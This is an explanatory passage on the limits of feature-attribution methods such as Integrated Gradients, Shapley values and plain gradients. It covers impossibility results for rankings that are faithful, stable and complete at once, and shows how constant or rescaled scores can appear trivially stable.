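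Two functions of one variable show why the theorem holds. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The first function, $f(x) = x$, is rising at the input. The second rises from 0 to 1.2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls to 1 at the input. Both are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so Integrated Gradients gives both a score of 1. Repeating the calculation gives the same score every time, but nobody can tell from the score alone whether a function is rising or falling at the input.

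The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. In this example, the gradient correctly gives 1 and −1. If a model has a gradient at the input, that gradient identifies the direction of change over a sufficiently small step. But no single step size works for all models, because a function can rise steeply at the input and then fall almost immediately.

The theorem is about what users can conclude for every model in a class, so a particular trained model may behave better. The paper therefore also tests neural networks on tables and images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. None of the experiments used language models.

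The proof covers continuous features and, according to the paper, extends to discrete features with more than a few values. It does not cover tokens that are only present or absent. Even for such tokens, Shapley values could not distinguish the earlier case in which either token was enough from the one in which the answer needed both.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concludes that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. The result depends on the Rashomon property, the existence of equally good models that use the features differently. Suppose two words always appear together, and one model relies on the first while another relies on the second. Faithful rankings for the two models put the words in opposite orders, so a single ranking for both must either be wrong for one model or leave the words unranked. This conflict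 between models doesn't prevent a method from being both faithful and stable for one model at different temperatures.

Constant scores are uninformative, but they meet every stability guarantee for scores, and averaging them has no sampling error. Selecting every token is just as stable, as Xue and colleagues point out, because there are no more tokens to add. Constant scores can also satisfy completeness, since giving each token an equal share of $f(X) - f(X')$ makes the scores add up to that difference without distinguishing one token from another.

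Shrinking the scores and adding a constant can also make an informative method look more stable than it is. Replacing each score $A_i$ with $0.1 A_i + 0.9$ preserves the ranking but cuts every absolute change to a tenth. When a score doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, its replacement rises only from 0.91 to 0.92, or about 1%. The replacement doesn't affect rank correlation, which is undefined for constant scores because they contain no ranking.
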